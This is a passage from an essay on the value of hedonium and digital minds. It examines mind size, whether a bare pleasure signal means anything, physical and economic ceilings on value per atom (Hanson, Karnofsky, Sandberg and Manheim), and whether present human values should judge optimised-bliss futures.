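| In proportion ($\alpha = 1$) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | No particular size |
| More than proportionally ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 32 million | 100,000 | 316 | One huge mind |

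Comparing animals gives little guidance on which row is right. The easiest way to compare them is to count neurons, but that assumes the middle row, with a human counting for as much as 100,000 bees. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who study the evolution of sentience, note that researchers often trace basic feelings to fairly compact systems beneath the cortex. If so, most neurons in the human brain do something other than produce basic feelings. Bostrom's argument about circuits that rejoin also suggests that neurons that do the same job and pool their signals may make a brain more reliable without giving it more experience.

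Both points favour the first row, but large brains may also make new kinds of feeling possible, such as grief or awe. One contributor to an online discussion of economic growth found it plausible that consciousness has economies of scale, so that a mind with a million times the computation of a human brain might have far more than a million times the welfare, but couldn't say whether the probability of this was closer to 10% or 90%. It could happen if welfare comes from combining abilities, such as hearing a song and remembering who used to sing it. Doubling the number of abilities from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

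Distance limits how far this can go. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so a mind that wide could have only a few dozen thoughts a day involving all its parts. If those parts must communicate to have a single experience, even someone who accepts the last row should probably prefer multiple large minds to one that fills a solar system.

Size may also affect how conscious a mind is. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. If pleasures can differ in this way, a tiny mind might feel pleasure of the maximum intensity but be only dimly aware of it, which would make the mind less valuable than that intensity suggests.

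Speed raises a similar question. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen asks whether it matters how long an experience lasts by the clock or how long it feels. Suppose a computer runs an hour of bliss at a thousandth of its normal speed. The program needs the same number of operations but takes 1,000 hours. If clock time matters, the slow run contains 1,000 times as much welfare, and slowing it further would add even more. If felt time matters, slowing it makes no difference. Any figure for welfare per computation therefore also assumes an answer to this question.

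### Whether a bare pleasure signal means anything

Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg's co-author on the aestivation hypothesis, argued in 2015 that a mind stripped down too far may no longer be happy. He starts with a crude program that stores a very high number under the name "happiness" and endlessly repeats that it is happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the program's output would mean that it was in agony. Nothing inside the program would have changed, so the label can't be what makes it happy.

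Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning by corresponding to the world. A simulated Napoleon in a simulated battle knows what a battle is, because he can predict roughly what will happen and find out when he is wrong. If particles came together by chance and briefly matched Napoleon's brain, their "thoughts" would correspond to nothing around them, so they would mean nothing.

Armstrong applies the same test to hedonium. If its bliss involves building on a happy memory, the program must form and retrieve memories, or "memory" is just another label. If it involves looking forward to something, the program must be capable of surprise. But identical programs in identical surroundings are either always right or always wrong, so he doubts they can really expect anything. He concludes that hedonium would need at least the complexity of a human mind, plus surroundings for it to interact with.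 He probably wouldn't object to huge numbers of rich, varied and extremely happy agents, but he doubts "hedonium" is the right word for them.

The best reply is that meaning and feeling are different. Someone who dreams of a battle feels real fear, although nothing in the dream corresponds to the bedroom. One reader similarly argued that nothing Armstrong had said ruled out the possibility that an animal could be just as happy as a person, despite understanding far less. Armstrong answered that such an animal would not be the humanlike agent he had in mind. He thus seems to concede that simpler hedonium might work if happiness doesn't require such an agent.

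But this reply doesn't explain what makes a signal pleasure rather than pain. A functionalist would probably point to the signal's effects on what a mind seeks and avoids. In a machine that only registers a maximum, the signal has no such effects, so a functionalist has reason to doubt that the machine feels pleasure. Someone who thinks pleasure is an intrinsic property of certain brain processes can avoid this problem, but has less reason to expect a computer to have that property.

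A functionalist could include the circuitry for seeking and avoiding but leave it idle. Bostrom's argument about splitting a computer depends on what each half would do with different inputs, which suggests that unused circuits can still matter. Armstrong would disagree, because he thinks the program must actually seek and avoid each time it runs. If idle circuits are enough, they would add mass but perhaps use little power, so they would reduce welfare per kilogram much more than welfare per joule.

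Armstrong's objection would reduce the possible gain but not eliminate it. Removing the invented factor of 1,000 for stripping down each mind cuts the earlier gain from 70 million to 70,000, or to 35,000 if the minds' surroundings take as much computation as the minds themselves.

### Whether feeling has a minimum cost

No known law of physics sets a minimum amount of energy for a feeling. Landauer's limit applies to erasing any bit, whether or not it has anything to do with experience. But feeling may require a certain amount of structure. Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat sentience as a trait that evolves only when its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. They suggest that even a simple feeling requires a system to combine information, evaluate it and use the result to guide behaviour over time.

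Some evidence suggests that experience might not take much hardware. The human brain uses a lot of energy for its size, but some researchers attribute this mainly to thinking rather than experience. Insects have central brain structures that combine information from several senses and help choose actions, and some researchers think these could support experience. A small animal might still have to devote a large share of its energy to such a system. Very small sentient minds may therefore be possible, but this isn't strong evidence for them, because nobody knows whether insects feel anything.

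Intense pain harms an animal more than mild pain does, since it disrupts hormones, feeding and immunity if it lasts. Alonso and Schuck-Paim think that artificial systems would escape most of this harm because a designer could widen the range of a signal. Armstrong's objection is strongest here, because storing a larger number under the name "pleasure" is no reason to think that anyone feels more of it. If widening the range did intensify experience, greater intensity would need almost no extra hardware, since one more bit doubles the largest number that a register can hold.

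A minimum cost would also change the best size for a mind. Suppose every mind needs $m$ units of computation before it can feel anything, and its welfare then grows with the square root of whatever it has beyond that. Welfare per unit of computation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{c-m}}{c},$$

which is greatest at $c = 2m$. The best minds are then twice the minimum size, whereas without a minimum they would be as small as possible. If welfare instead grows in proportion to the computation beyond $m$, efficiency is proportional to $1 - m/c$ and larger minds always do better, but the advantage soon runs out. A mind ten times the minimum size achieves 90% of the highest possible efficiency, and one a hundred times the minimum achieves 99%.

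## Whether there is a ceiling on value per atom

Estimated gains over a human brain range from a factor of 2 to 700 trillion, and future designers might do better. Economists have argued about whether such improvements must eventually stop, because an economy with a limited supply of atoms can keep growing only by getting more value from each one.

### Economic growth and the supply of atoms

Robin Hanson, an economist who co-wrote the reply to the aestivation paper, worked out what continued growth would require. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, started from a world economy that doubles about every 15 years. In 10,000 years it would double 667 times and grow by a factor of about $10^{200}$. Nobody could travel more than 10,000 light-years in that time, but he generously counted all the matter within a million light-years, about $10^{70}$ atoms. Today's economy supports about $10^{10}$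 people, so each atom would have to support

$$\frac{10^{200} \times 10^{10}}{10^{70}} = 10^{140}$$

people at today's standard of living, or one person living $10^{140}$ times as well, or some mixture.

Hanson thought that $10^{140}$ lives per atom was physically impossible, and Lloyd's limit on computing supports him. A kilogram contains roughly $10^{25}$ atoms, so the limit works out to about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations per second for each atom. That is enough for 50 billion minds on Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing a mind needs. Even if one operation per second could sustain a life as good as ours, the number of lives per atom would fall short of Hanson's figure by a factor of $10^{114}$. Growth on Hanson's scale would therefore have to come mostly from improving lives rather than adding more.

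Another economist, Bryan Caplan, saw no problem with that. In a 2009 post on the economics site Econlib, he objected to an earlier version of Hanson's claim, arguing that economics is "about value, not matter". If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia. The simulation wouldn't need to be accurate in microscopic detail, so it might not take much computing.

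A reader replied that computing power is limited too, so a civilisation would have to choose between running more minds and giving existing minds richer surroundings. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how good a life a given amount of computing could provide. In a second Econlib post, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine that makes whatever this person thinks happen inside it. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely greater than ours.

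One answer is that satisfying infinitely many desires need not produce infinite welfare. Jordan Amdahl, commenting under the post, supposed that the machine's user satisfies the strongest desires first, so each new one adds less. If the first adds 1 unit of welfare and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but reaching 10 takes over 12,000 desires. Caplan's example doesn't show which pattern is right.

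### The dice gamble

Hanson tried to measure how good such a life would have to be by asking what someone would risk to get it. Suppose a person living at subsistence level can either rise for certain to today's average standard of living, which is 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and rise to $10^{140}$ times subsistence if every die shows a 1. Assume they stay at subsistence if any die shows another number.

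Let $u(c)$ be the person's utility, a number representing how much they value living at $c$ times subsistence. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the gamble if the chance of winning is greater than

$$p = \frac{u(20) - u(1)}{u(10^{140}) - u(1)}.$$

The answer depends almost entirely on how fast utility rises with the standard of living:

| Utility function | Utility at 20 | Utility at $10^{140}$ | Chance needed | Most dice worth rolling |
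|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{c}$ | 4.47 | $10^{70}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-70}$ | 69 |
| $\sqrt[4]{c}$ | 2.11 | $10^{35}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-35}$ | 34 |
| $\ln c$ | 3.00 | 322 | 0.93% | 2 |
| $1 - 1/c$ | 0.95 | Just under 1 | 95% | None |
| $c$ up to 20, then flat | 20 | 20 | No chance short of certainty | None |

With a square-root utility function, rolling 69 dice gives an expected utility of 11, well above the 4.47 from the sure thing. Hanson wrote that someone with a fourth-root function would roll 35 dice, but that gamble is slightly worse than the sure thing, with an expected utility of 2.00 against 2.11. With 34 dice, the expected utility is 11. This error doesn't affect his argument.

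The logarithm makes a much larger difference, because each tenfold rise in living standards adds the same amount of utility. The prize is therefore worth only about 108 times as much as the sure thing. Hanson also considered an economy that doubles every century for a million years, which would require a standard of living $10^{2950}$ times higher with one person per atom. Someone with logarithmic utility would still give up the sure thing only for a chance of at least about 1 in 2,300 of getting it. The function $1-1/c$ has an upper limit of 1, and the sure thing already provides 95% of that, so no prize could justify giving it up for a chance below 95%.

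Hanson thinks people would refuse the 69 dice, because no experience is so enjoyable that they would prefer such a tiny chance of it to a big, certain improvement. He gave no survey evidence, but his prediction is plausible. If he is right, people's utility doesn't keep rising as the square root or fourth root of their living standards all the way to $10^{140}$. But it could still rise as the logarithm, which has no upper limit.

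Some researchers have suggested that the value a brain assigns to something should stop increasing at some point, because neurons can fire only so fast. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021), a paper about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, reports this argument along with Martin's objection that some people always want more money. The objection is weak, since someone with the utility function $1-1/c$, which never reaches 1, also always wants more. The argument from neurons is stronger, but it applies only to brains like ours, and a designer could build a mind with faster parts or more of them.

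For present people, the limit could be surprisingly low. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when the economic growth AI might bring would be worth a risk of human extinction. Jones finds that with logarithmic utility, large gains in consumption can justify a one in three chance of extinction. With greater risk aversion, utility has an upper limit and the acceptable risk is much smaller.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary for non-economists, gives upper limits on the utility of a year of life in two of his examples. Measured in multiples of today's annual consumption, the limits are 7 and 6.5. With the functions he uses, today's utility is already 6 in both examples. Unlimited wealth could therefore make a year of life at most a sixth better in the first and a twelfth better in the second. But these limits apply to each person, so they don't limit the value of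 having more people.

The dice gamble can't show what other minds could feel. Hanson allowed that "perhaps one could design creatures with such values". A person's choice in the gamble also depends on both how much they value the prize and how they feel about risk. They might agree that the prize is $10^{70}$ times as good as the sure thing and still refuse to give up a decent life for a gamble they are practically certain to lose.

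Hanson's answer to Caplan's second post included a version without risk. He asked whether the user of the machine would accept half their income for most of their life in return for spending a tiny fraction of that life as a god. This version can't test very large ratios. If the shortest noticeable experience lasts a tenth of a second, an 80-year life contains only about 25 billion of them, so a $10^{-140}$ share of a life would be far too short to notice.

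### An experience worth more than the world economy

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended a version of Hanson's argument that assumes slower growth. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, the galaxy will need to support more than one of today's world economies per atom. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is conceivable. If people valued some new experience at $10^{85}$ dollars, one person having it would be enough, because that is $10^{71}$ times what the world now produces in a year.

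He uses another gamble to convey how good the experience would have to be. Someone who is risk-neutral and values their own life at no more than about a year of world output should accept a gamble that gives them a 1 in $10^{71}$ chance of the experience and otherwise kills them immediately. If the galaxy had one person for each of its $10^{70}$ atoms, and all of them took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they would all die.

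Karnofsky then considered a more familiar kind of happiness. He supposed that the best second of your life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every second of a "perfect year" is as good as that one. A perfect year would then be worth one world economy for each second, which he put at about $3 \times 10^8$. But a year has only about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so his figure is ten times too high. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be $3 \times 10^{77}$ world economies, not $3 \times 10^{78}$.

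At 2% growth, the economy would reach the corrected figure about a century sooner, after roughly 9,000 years instead of the 9,150 he gives. The mistake hardly matters, because an exponentially growing economy grows tenfold so quickly. After another 1,200 years, each atom would have to support someone whose year was 20 billion times better than perfect.

The same fact limits what we can learn from the example. Karnofsky assumed a value for the best second, and multiplying it by a trillion would allow only about 1,400 more years of growth. His argument that 2% growth cannot last for tens of thousands of years is good, but it is compatible with a very high ceiling. He himself thinks that if people discovered the basic principles of what they value, they might quickly arrange the galaxy's matter in nearly the best way possible.

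One critic replied that Karnofsky was wrong to assume that happiness rises in proportion to economic output, and that willingness to risk death rises in proportion to happiness. Output per person is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, yet few Greeks would accept a 50% chance of death to move there. American output per person is also about 50 times that of the Roman Empire, so by Karnofsky's reasoning an American should accept almost a 49 in 50 chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome.

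The critic guessed that an American has only about five times as much net happiness as an ancient Roman did. Most people would still choose life as an ancient Roman over a 1 in 6 chance of staying in America if they died otherwise. The critic explained this by saying that dying is bad in itself, besides ending a good life. But those odds don't test the claim, because a risk-neutral person who valued American life five times as highly would also refuse any chance below 1 in 5. Many people would probably refuse a 1 in 4 chance as well, which that risk-neutral person would accept.

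The point about happiness works against anyone who infers welfare from economic output. Karnofsky tries to avoid it by saying he means growth in whatever makes output valuable. But then recent growth in measured output is poor evidence that this kind of value has been growing at 2%. The point about death works against Karnofsky's gamble, and he admits that its assumption of risk-neutrality is "iffy". It doesn't work against Hanson's gamble, because the loser there stays at subsistence.

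Neither point is a reason to expect a higher ceiling on welfare. If happiness rises more slowly than output, a very rich future contains less happiness than you would expect from its wealth.

### Finitely many states

The same critic found it odd that physics might set a maximum value for an atom, as though value were a constant like the speed of light. But a maximum doesn't require a new constant. It exists whenever a piece of matter has only finitely many possible states and each state has a finite value, because at least one state must then be at least as good as all the others.

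In a comment on Hanson's post, Toby Ord raised three problems with supporting Hanson by claiming that a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. This claim is a conjecture, although most people who know about it think it is probably true. Even if it is true, we don't know how high the maximum value is or how fast it grows with the region's volume. And some arrangement of matter might have infinite value.

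His point about not knowing the height of the maximum seems clearly right. Bekenstein's limit allows a hydrogen atom at most about 2.3 million bits, or roughly $10^{690{,}000}$ states. That is far more than $10^{140}$, so counting states cannot rule out the value per atom that Hanson's growth would require. The count doesn't make such a value likely either, because almost all of those states might be worthless.

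How fast value grows with volume matters because one atom's share may depend on how many others it works with. The table shows value per atom under three invented rules for a device of $N$ atoms:

| Value of the whole device | 10 atoms | 20 atoms | 40 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $N^{1.5}$ | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| $2^N$ | 102 | 52,000 | 27 billion |

Every entry is finite, but only the top row has a fixed ceiling per atom. The middle row applies if consciousness has economies of scale. The bottom row would apply if a device's value equalled the number of states it could be in, since each atom that stores a bit doubles that number.

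### Growth with the cube of time

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the aestivation paper, has also tried to show that value must be finite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, assume that current physics is roughly correct and that minds are physical. They begin with economic growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so after time $t$ a civilisation can have reached at most the mass inside a sphere of radius $ct$:

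$$M(t) = \frac{4\pi}{3}\rho c^3 t^3,$$

where $\rho$ is the average density of matter. If each kilogram can yield only a fixed amount of value, total value eventually grows no faster than $t^3$. The annual growth rate is then at most $3/t$, or 0.03% after 10,000 years and 0.003% after 100,000. Over much longer periods, growth is slower still, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

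Their examples show how little making each kilogram more valuable helps sustain growth. They imagine turning the Milky Way's entire mass, about $3 \times 10^{42}$ kilograms, into $4 \times 10^{40}$ people, ignoring the need for food and air. Each person produces $10^{100}$ dollars of value a year, which is $10^{86}$ times what the whole world produces now. Reaching that total output over 100,000 years would take average growth of only about 0.3% a year.

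So the end of rapid growth would be very weak evidence of a low ceiling. Sandberg and Manheim also recognise, in their appendix, that value might not grow in proportion to matter. Each extra bit of storage doubles the largest number a civilisation can represent, so if value could be as large as that number, it could grow exponentially with matter and energy. They don't endorse this measure of value, and Armstrong's objection to the program that stores a high number under the name "happiness" also applies to it. But the cubic limit depends on rejecting such measures.

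The limit on storage does not depend on any assumption about what is valuable. Using Bekenstein's limit, Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way could store at most $2.5 \times 10^{106}$ bits and the reachable universe $8.3 \times 10^{121}$. Elsewhere they give $10^{134}$ bits for the Milky Way, by multiplying the limit for one cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. The limit grows with surface area, not volume, so the smaller figure is the one to use. Either way, the number of possible states is finite.

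### What a physical mind can rank

Sandberg and Manheim define one outcome as more valuable than another if someone choosing between them would pick it. A physical mind can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so the best one can be only finitely many steps above the worst.

This is true, but the number of steps doesn't measure the amount of value. Someone who ranks a headache, an ordinary day and a day of bliss has two steps between the worst and the best, no matter how good the bliss is. Preferences between gambles can show how large the steps are. If a person prefers a 1% chance of bliss to a certain ordinary day, and values the outcome of losing at zero, then they value the bliss more than 100 times as much as the ordinary day.

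Some people claim that one good is infinitely better than another. This is a lexical preference, in which any amount of the better good outweighs every amount of the other. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent such preferences if the supply of goods is finite. Suppose that someone ranks A above B and B above C in this way, and the universe can contain at most $M$ of each. Let $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ be the amounts that exist. A utility function that works is

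$$U = N_C + (M+1)N_B + (M+1)^2 N_A.$$

If $M$ is 10, a C is worth 1, a B is worth 11 and an A is worth 121. Ten Bs and ten Cs are worth 120 in total, so one A is still worth more than all of them together. The paper's formula gives A a weight of $M^2+1$, which is slightly too small, because A would then be worth only 101, less than the Bs and Cs. With the correction, the method extends to any finite number of goods. The paper's most extreme example is a person who lexically prefers filling the galaxy with one kind of hedonium to filling it with a second, the second to a third, and so on.

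The method also covers people who think no amount of bliss could make up for one mind in extreme agony. They could assign the agony a finite weight greater than that of all the bliss the reachable universe could hold. Whenever the outcomes of a choice are certain, this gives the same answers as calling the agony infinitely bad.

A commenter on *The upper limit of value*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, objected that the weights depend on facts about the universe. If the universe turned out to have room for 20 Bs, they would have a utility of 220 and outweigh an A. The person's utility function would then have to change even though their values hadn't. This is a good reason not to treat the formula as an account of what these people value. It is less of a problem for the claim that a finite formula exists, because someone who knew the true maximum could always choose large enough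 weights.

### Very small probabilities

Lexical preferences are harder to represent when outcomes are uncertain. With the weights above, a 1% chance of one A has an expected utility of 1.21, so one B for certain is better. Someone who would give up a B for any chance of an A, however small, would choose the 1% chance. No finite weight can represent this person's preferences unless probabilities have a minimum size.

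Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine Robert, who prefers a $10^{-100}$ chance of 100 billion dollars to one dollar for certain. After the gamble, his bank statement shows the money, but the bank might have made a mistake, and a newspaper report of his win might be a hoax. Even if all the evidence he could ever collect raised the odds that he had won by a factor of $10^{50}$, they would still be only 1 in $10^{50}$. They find it absurd to choose a prize he could never believe he had received.

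They suggest that evidence can favour a claim by odds of at most about $e^{10^{123}}$ to 1, where $e^{10^{123}}$ is the number of quantum states of the visible universe. An event too improbable for even this evidence to establish should play no part in decisions. This allows extremely large values, but not infinite ones.

People sometimes have good reason to believe that something extremely improbable happened. Anyone who watches 100 rolls of a ten-sided die sees a sequence that had a $10^{-100}$ chance. They can safely believe it, since a mistake would hardly ever produce that exact sequence. A prize is different if everyone knows the winning sequence in advance, because a hoaxer could fake that sequence. The argument about Robert works for prizes like this.

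This argument is less convincing for people who care about more than what they will come to believe. A parent may want their children to be happy after the parent's death, although the parent will never learn whether they are. Similarly, someone could value a tiny chance of a magnificent distant future that nobody alive today could confirm. Sandberg and Manheim also argue that a physical mind can't form or use arbitrarily small probabilities. This seems a better reason for a minimum probability, since it applies whatever the person cares about.

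### Infinite universes and infinite atoms

Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought infinite value was more plausible than the paper suggests. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of you who make the same choices for the same reasons. If you count their choices as consequences of your own decision, you could affect an infinite amount of value. The commenter added that people might be able to create new universes. Sandberg and Manheim reply that places we cannot influence make no difference to our decisions, but the commenter's argument is that we do influence what our copies choose.

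A reader commenting on the EA Forum version of *The upper limit of value* put the chance that physics is wrong about finite limits at more than 0.1%. Any nonzero chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. Sandberg and Manheim concede in the paper that this follows if their argument has any chance of being wrong, but they think physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways.

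These objections are stronger against a limit on total value than against a limit on value per atom. Infinitely many copies of a happy person would contain infinitely many atoms, and each atom would produce no more value than it would in a single copy. New physics would remove the ceiling on value per atom only if it allowed unlimited value within a finite amount of matter, for example through unlimited computation.

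### A high ceiling and values that level off

A physical ceiling on value per atom is compatible with the linear view that the best achievable value grows in proportion to resources. If an atom can produce at most $v$ units of value, then $N$ atoms can produce at most $vN$. Doubling the number of atoms doubles this maximum, which is finite only because the number of atoms is finite.

A bounded view, such as the Saturation View, instead holds that value could not exceed some limit even if matter were unlimited. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) warns that adopting such a limit to avoid infinite expected values has a serious drawback, because it changes our values even in finite cases. For example, we could no longer say that creating another happy life is equally good however many others there are, and physics alone gives no reason to accept that change.

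The height of the physical ceiling depends on what produces value. Suppose that welfare is proportional to the number of operations a computer performs, and that each operation is worth as much as one in a human brain. If a 1.5-kilogram brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, that is about $7 \times 10^{14}$ per kilogram. Lloyd's limit of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second per kilogram would then put the ceiling at about $10^{36}$ times the brain's welfare per kilogram. Limits on energy and cooling would keep any realistic machine far below it. If each operation could also produce 100,000 times as much welfare, the ceiling would rise to about $10^{41}$, still far less than Hanson's 10,000 years of growth would require.

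## Whether present human values should decide

The experience-machine studies suggest that many people today would refuse a future of optimised bliss, even after hearing how much welfare it would contain, though the number depends heavily on how researchers put the question. If most people did refuse, that wouldn't show that such a future would be bad. Hedonists think people can be wrong about the value of pleasure. Other philosophers would ask what the same people would want after more reflection, and some would deny that anything could overrule what they want now. Some critics think nobody can settle the question in advance.

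### Whether pleasure is good whatever people prefer

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette makes the boldest case for overruling the refusal. She argues that the good feeling of pleasure is intrinsically good by definition. Something is intrinsically good if its value comes from its own internal properties, unlike a cake, whose value depends on how much people enjoy it. Rawlette thinks a scientist listing every quality of conscious experience, from colours to smells, could describe two of them only as "good" and "bad", so an accurate description of experience already includes facts about value.

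If she is right, we can learn very little from the refusal. The intrinsic value of a possible future depends on the feelings of whoever lives in it, but people often judge it by how they themselves feel when they imagine it. Someone who shudders at the idea of hedonium learns nothing from that reaction about how hedonium would feel.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no definition of this kind can be right, because someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Rawlette agrees that the question stays open for "good" in general, since pleasure can have bad effects, but she thinks it closes once we ask only about intrinsic value. If someone insisted that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether they meant the same feelings as we do. That seems right, but it shows only that pleasure has some intrinsic value.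 Most pluralists accept this and think that other things have intrinsic value too.

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, tries to rule out those other things by comparing the ways in which people form moral beliefs:

1. We should trust a belief only as far as the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs.
2. Introspection reliably tells us what our experiences are like, for example that sounds have volume. It also tells us that pleasure is good.
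3. No other process reliably produces moral beliefs. Societies have disagreed about slavery and genocide, so many of them must have been wrong, and evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive, whether or not they were true.
4. Pleasure is therefore probably the only good thing.

If half of all societies permitted slavery and half forbade it, the process that gave them those beliefs was right only half the time. Introspection has a much better record. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that someone enjoying a meal can tell that their pleasure is good in the same way that someone looking at a lemon can tell that their experience of yellow is bright.

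Both arguments are weakest where they move from how pleasure feels to what anyone should do about it. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, agreeing that pleasure feels good and that we can't be wrong about the feeling. The nihilist still has no reason to conclude that anyone should create more pleasure. Rawlette's definition would connect the feeling to that conclusion, but the argument would then depend entirely on the definition, and nobody can confirm a definition by introspection.

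Rawlette's evidence about pain has the same problem, because a feeling can motivate the person who has it without giving anyone else a reason to act. The doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. When he tried a system that caused pain in another part of the body, they preferred to switch it off. Rawlette infers that a bad feeling motivates people in a way that a neutral signal cannot.

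Introspection also can't show whether the billionth copy of a blissful experience adds as much value as the first. Sinhababu treats it as true by definition that a world with more goodness is, in that respect, better. Someone who accepts the Saturation View can agree and still deny that each new copy adds as much goodness as the last.

Even a correct theory of value might not permit anyone to override a refusal. Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a public statement refusing to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour drugs her, puts her in one, and replaces her with an android that her family can't tell from the original. She now has more pleasure than before. Many people would think the neighbour has wronged her, whether or not her life goes better, because the choice was hers. Carlsmith considers it foolish to dismiss hedonium by picturing a drugged laboratory rat,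 but he argues that an intuition about Phoebe's right to choose has as good a claim to be moral knowledge as an intuition about the value of a hot bath.

### What people would want after reflection

Shulman notes under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that someone who had felt both extreme pleasure and extreme pain might weigh them differently. This applies here too, because nobody has felt pleasure as intense as hedonium's would be, so anyone who refuses hedonium does so without knowing how it feels.

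This suggests asking what people would value if they knew more. On one popular view, something is valuable for a person if and because they would value it after some ideal process of reflection, perhaps with full information, a vivid imagination and time to resolve contradictions. This view accounts well for simple mistakes. For example, a man who tries to make his puppy happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot, would stop if he found out.

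Hedonium is a harder case because the missing information is an experience that may change whoever has it. Suppose people who try a bliss machine come out convinced that such bliss is the highest good. They may have discovered how good it is, or the machine may have given them an addiction they now endorse. They would say the same thing either way, so asking them can't show which happened.

The order of experiences could matter too. Take two people who start with the same values. One tries the machine at twenty and then raises a family, which seems dull by comparison. The other raises a family first and finds the machine empty. Both end up with the same information, but they disagree, and no further fact shows which of them reflected in the right order.

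Someone has to choose how people should reflect on their values. Facts alone don't determine how to weigh bliss against friendship, so full information wouldn't settle the matter. People could follow their present wishes about how to reflect, but those wishes may conflict or rest on mistakes. They could instead let their ideal selves choose the process, but this is circular because the process shapes those selves, and almost any process would be approved by the selves it produced. If someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you would approve of the brainwashing because it led you to pursue paperclips.

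One philosopher drawn to this view imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny machines, and says this is a little like happiness but probably not conscious. He can't tell whether his other self has seen something precious or has become an alien.

Reflection can still be useful. If nearly every version of you opposed torturing cats, however they had reflected, you would have good reason to think torturing cats is a mistake, even if those versions disagreed about bliss. One reader of the galaxy example suggested proceeding in small steps, with each slightly wiser self choosing the next. The reader expected this to fix the most obvious problems and then lead back to hard questions about values. Another reader warned people with firm convictions against relying on all ways of reflecting to reach the same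 conclusions. If the conclusions differ, those people could give up something they would have fought for and gain nothing they care about.

People might refuse hedonium out of ignorance, but they might later accept it through a process they have no reason to trust. They have to use their present values to decide which of their possible future selves to trust.

### Whether anything can overrule present values

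If nothing is valuable independently of what anyone cares about, no outside standard can show that the refusal is a mistake. Rawlette quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who holds that even the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Yudkowsky similarly argued that any standard for improving on human values must come from human brains. Both claims still allow people to use some of their present values to criticise others. But someone could go further and say that present values should count exactly as they are. If this person learned that a thousand years of reflection would make them love hedonium, they could accept that as a fact about themselves and still see no reason to change what they care about today.

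The history of moral change is a reason not to make any generation's values permanent. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. Sinhababu points out that the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. If its first audiences could have fixed human values for ever, people might still own slaves. Rawlette, following the philosopher Peter Singer, adds that people have tended to favour those who resemble them in race, sex or religion, and have later recognised this as bias. She thinks the same bias affects how people value animals' pleasure, and it could easily affect how they value the pleasure of digital minds.

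A defender of present values can reply that we call these changes progress because we judge them by the values they produced. The Overcoming Bias review *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* makes a related point about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. People from past civilisations would find little in the book about satisfying their desires, because Bostrom writes hardly anything about honour or enjoying the grief of the conquered. They might see our values as a terrible decline. If every change in values looks like progress to the people it produces, the apparent progress so far is poor evidence that the next change will be an improvement.

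However, some changes correct errors that people could have recognised at the time. Those who defended slavery often believed that enslaved people were less rational, which was false by ordinary standards of evidence. Sinhababu warns that such beliefs are often excuses for moral views that people already hold, so correcting them might not have changed many minds. But anyone who is glad that earlier values didn't last has a reason, by their own present values, to let those values be corrected too.

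Past moral change offers much less support for hedonism. Abolishing slavery and caring more about animals both widened the range of beings whose lives count. Neither required people to think that a good life consists only of pleasure, and campaigners against slavery gave great weight to freedom.

### Whether anyone can know the best future in advance

Cosmos Institute rejects the idea that a theorist can work out the best future. Its 2026 essay, a response to the Saturation View, draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who argued that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their abilities. John Stuart Mill, who took the epigraph to *On Liberty* from Humboldt, thought people differ so much that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them. Societies therefore have to learn by permitting "experiments in living". On this account, variety matters because it helps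 people discover what is worth caring about, whereas MacAskill values it for its own sake.

The essay adds that much of this knowledge is practical and scattered among families, traders and craftspeople, so no planner could collect it. It then uses Karl Popper's argument that if human knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will learn only tomorrow. That includes what we will learn about value. Someone ranking possible futures in 1700 could not have given any weight to the pleasures of cinema, and MacAskill's landscape of possible experiences might have similar gaps.

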